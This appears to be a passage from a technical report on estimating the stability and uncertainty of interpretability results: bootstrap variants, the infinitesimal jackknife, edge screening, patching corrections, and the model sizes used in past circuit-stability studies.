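The bag of little bootstraps reduces the number of examples each rerun processes. The researcher might draw ten subsets of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of 100,000. They then draw 100 resamples from each subset, each the size of the full dataset, so each distinct prompt appears about 100 times per resample. The analysis can treat repeats as weights, so it processes only 1,000 distinct prompts instead of the roughly 63,000 in an ordinary resample. The researcher calculates an error bar from each subset and averages the ten.

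Even with ten times as many resamples, this takes about a sixth of the computation if the cost is proportional to the number of distinct prompts. It saves nothing for learned masks with a fixed number of training steps, and it can't help when the data come from only 15 templates.

The method also works better for error bars than for selection frequencies. A mean over 1,000 prompts has ten times the standard error of a mean over 100,000, so each subset is centred on a much noisier estimate. If one edge leads another by four standard errors in the full dataset, the same gap is only 0.4 standard errors in a subset, and the weaker edge will lead in about a third of the subsets. Averaging the selection frequencies over the subsets would make a clear ranking look like a near-tie.

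The infinitesimal jackknife needs no resamples. It calculates how fast the result would change if one example counted slightly more. With $U_i$ for that rate of change, the estimated variance is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^2$$

For a mean, $U_i$ is the example's value minus the mean. The five attribution scores 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 differ from their mean of 1.0 by −0.6, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The squares of these differences add up to 0.66, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.66/25} = 0.16$, the same as with the bootstrap.

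For a logistic probe, the rates of change come from the second derivatives of the training loss at the fitted weights. For a probe with 12,800 dimensions, these derivatives form a matrix of 164 million numbers, which takes up less than 1 GB. The SAE with a million features has about 26 billion weights, so its matrix would be far too large to store.

The infinitesimal jackknife doesn't work for selections. If the edge ranked 200th is ahead of the edge ranked 201st, a small enough change in the weight of one prompt doesn't change the circuit. All the rates of change are therefore zero, and so is the estimated uncertainty, even for a circuit that might change in half of all resamples. The method can still estimate the standard error of the gap between the two edges.

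Screening reduces the number of edges to resample. A researcher could score all 150 million edges once and resample only the top 1%, which would cut the storage for 1,000 prompts from 600 GB to 6 GB. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* suggests a fast EAP pass before the slower mask training for a similar reason. But an edge that EAP scores too low can't be recovered later, so the screen has to keep many more edges than the final circuit will contain.

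Screening also changes the error bound of stability selection. Keeping 500 of 32,491 edges per run gives a limit of 9.6 false edges at a threshold of 0.9. If the researcher first discards 90% of the edges using separate data, only 3,249 candidates remain and the limit rises to 96. Repeating the screening inside every half-sample preserves the original bound but requires scores for all 32,491 edges each time.

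A few exact measurements can make a low-compute screen more accurate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that on a single prompt the errors of many gradient estimates have the same sign. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error of a representative sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

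Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues learned each attention head's typical error from calibration prompts and corrected for it, which reduced the error of the average effects on a factual recall task by 75% to 79%. They project that the correction will save more compute than calibration uses within a few thousand prompts. If every resample uses the same correction, though, any mistake in it affects them all and doesn't show up as variation between them. The researcher should therefore resample the calibration prompts as well, which takes little compute once their exact measurements are saved.

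Resampling components instead of edges gives the largest saving. The illustrative model has about 10,100 heads and MLP blocks, so their scores on 1,000 prompts take up only 40 MB. However, the result no longer shows which connections matter, and it can miss a component whose edges have opposite effects. If one edge from a head raises the score of the correct answer by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the head's total effect is about zero and it will seldom be selected.

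A compromise is to find the stable components first and then resample the edges between them. Two hundred heads have at most about 60,000 edges between them, less than twice the number in GPT-2 small. This method recovers the connections but misses heads whose effects cancelled out in the first step.

### The models that researchers have tested

Most stability studies of circuits used models far smaller than the illustrative one.

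| Study | Largest language model | What the researchers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 0.1 billion parameters | 1,000 random deletions of prompts |
| Méloux and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 100 bootstrap resamples |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Three extractions per condition |
| Parekh | Gemma-2, 2 billion | Up to 25 pruning settings |

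A model with 200 billion parameters is 100 times larger than the largest of these. Méloux and colleagues did not run exact patching on models larger than GPT-2 small because of the compute required. Studies of probes and SAEs used somewhat larger models, such as OLMo-2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they tested the accuracy of estimated effects, and they note that accurate effects for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

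Size alone doesn't prevent circuit discovery. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports using 32 H100 GPUs to find circuits in CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". Prompts with an instruction yielded a circuit of 1,041 edges, and prompts with worked examples yielded one of 1,464 edges. The two circuits shared 653 edges. According to the paper, this overlap suggests that the same mechanism explains much of the model's performance in both cases.

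Those numbers give a Jaccard index of 0.35, far above chance. But with only one circuit per prompt type, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts and how much from the discovery method. In Pythia-1.4B, repeated extractions from a single condition overlapped by only 0.385 on average. One more circuit per prompt type would have allowed a first comparison, but would have doubled the compute.

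*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for models with several billion parameters that includes two stability checks. The first compares circuits from different samples of a task. The second measures how much the effect of an intervention, such as pruning the model, varies when the circuit is rediscovered. The second check is optional because it requires repeated discovery. Seth and colleagues used a single seed in their own intervention experiments and left measuring that variation at scale to future work.

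Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe on Gemini, Google's production model, with 100 seeds. This was feasible because only the probes had to be retrained. Their intervals don't measure how stable a circuit or an SAE feature would be in a model of that size. Results from small models may not hold there either, since circuit overlap generally fell as models grew.
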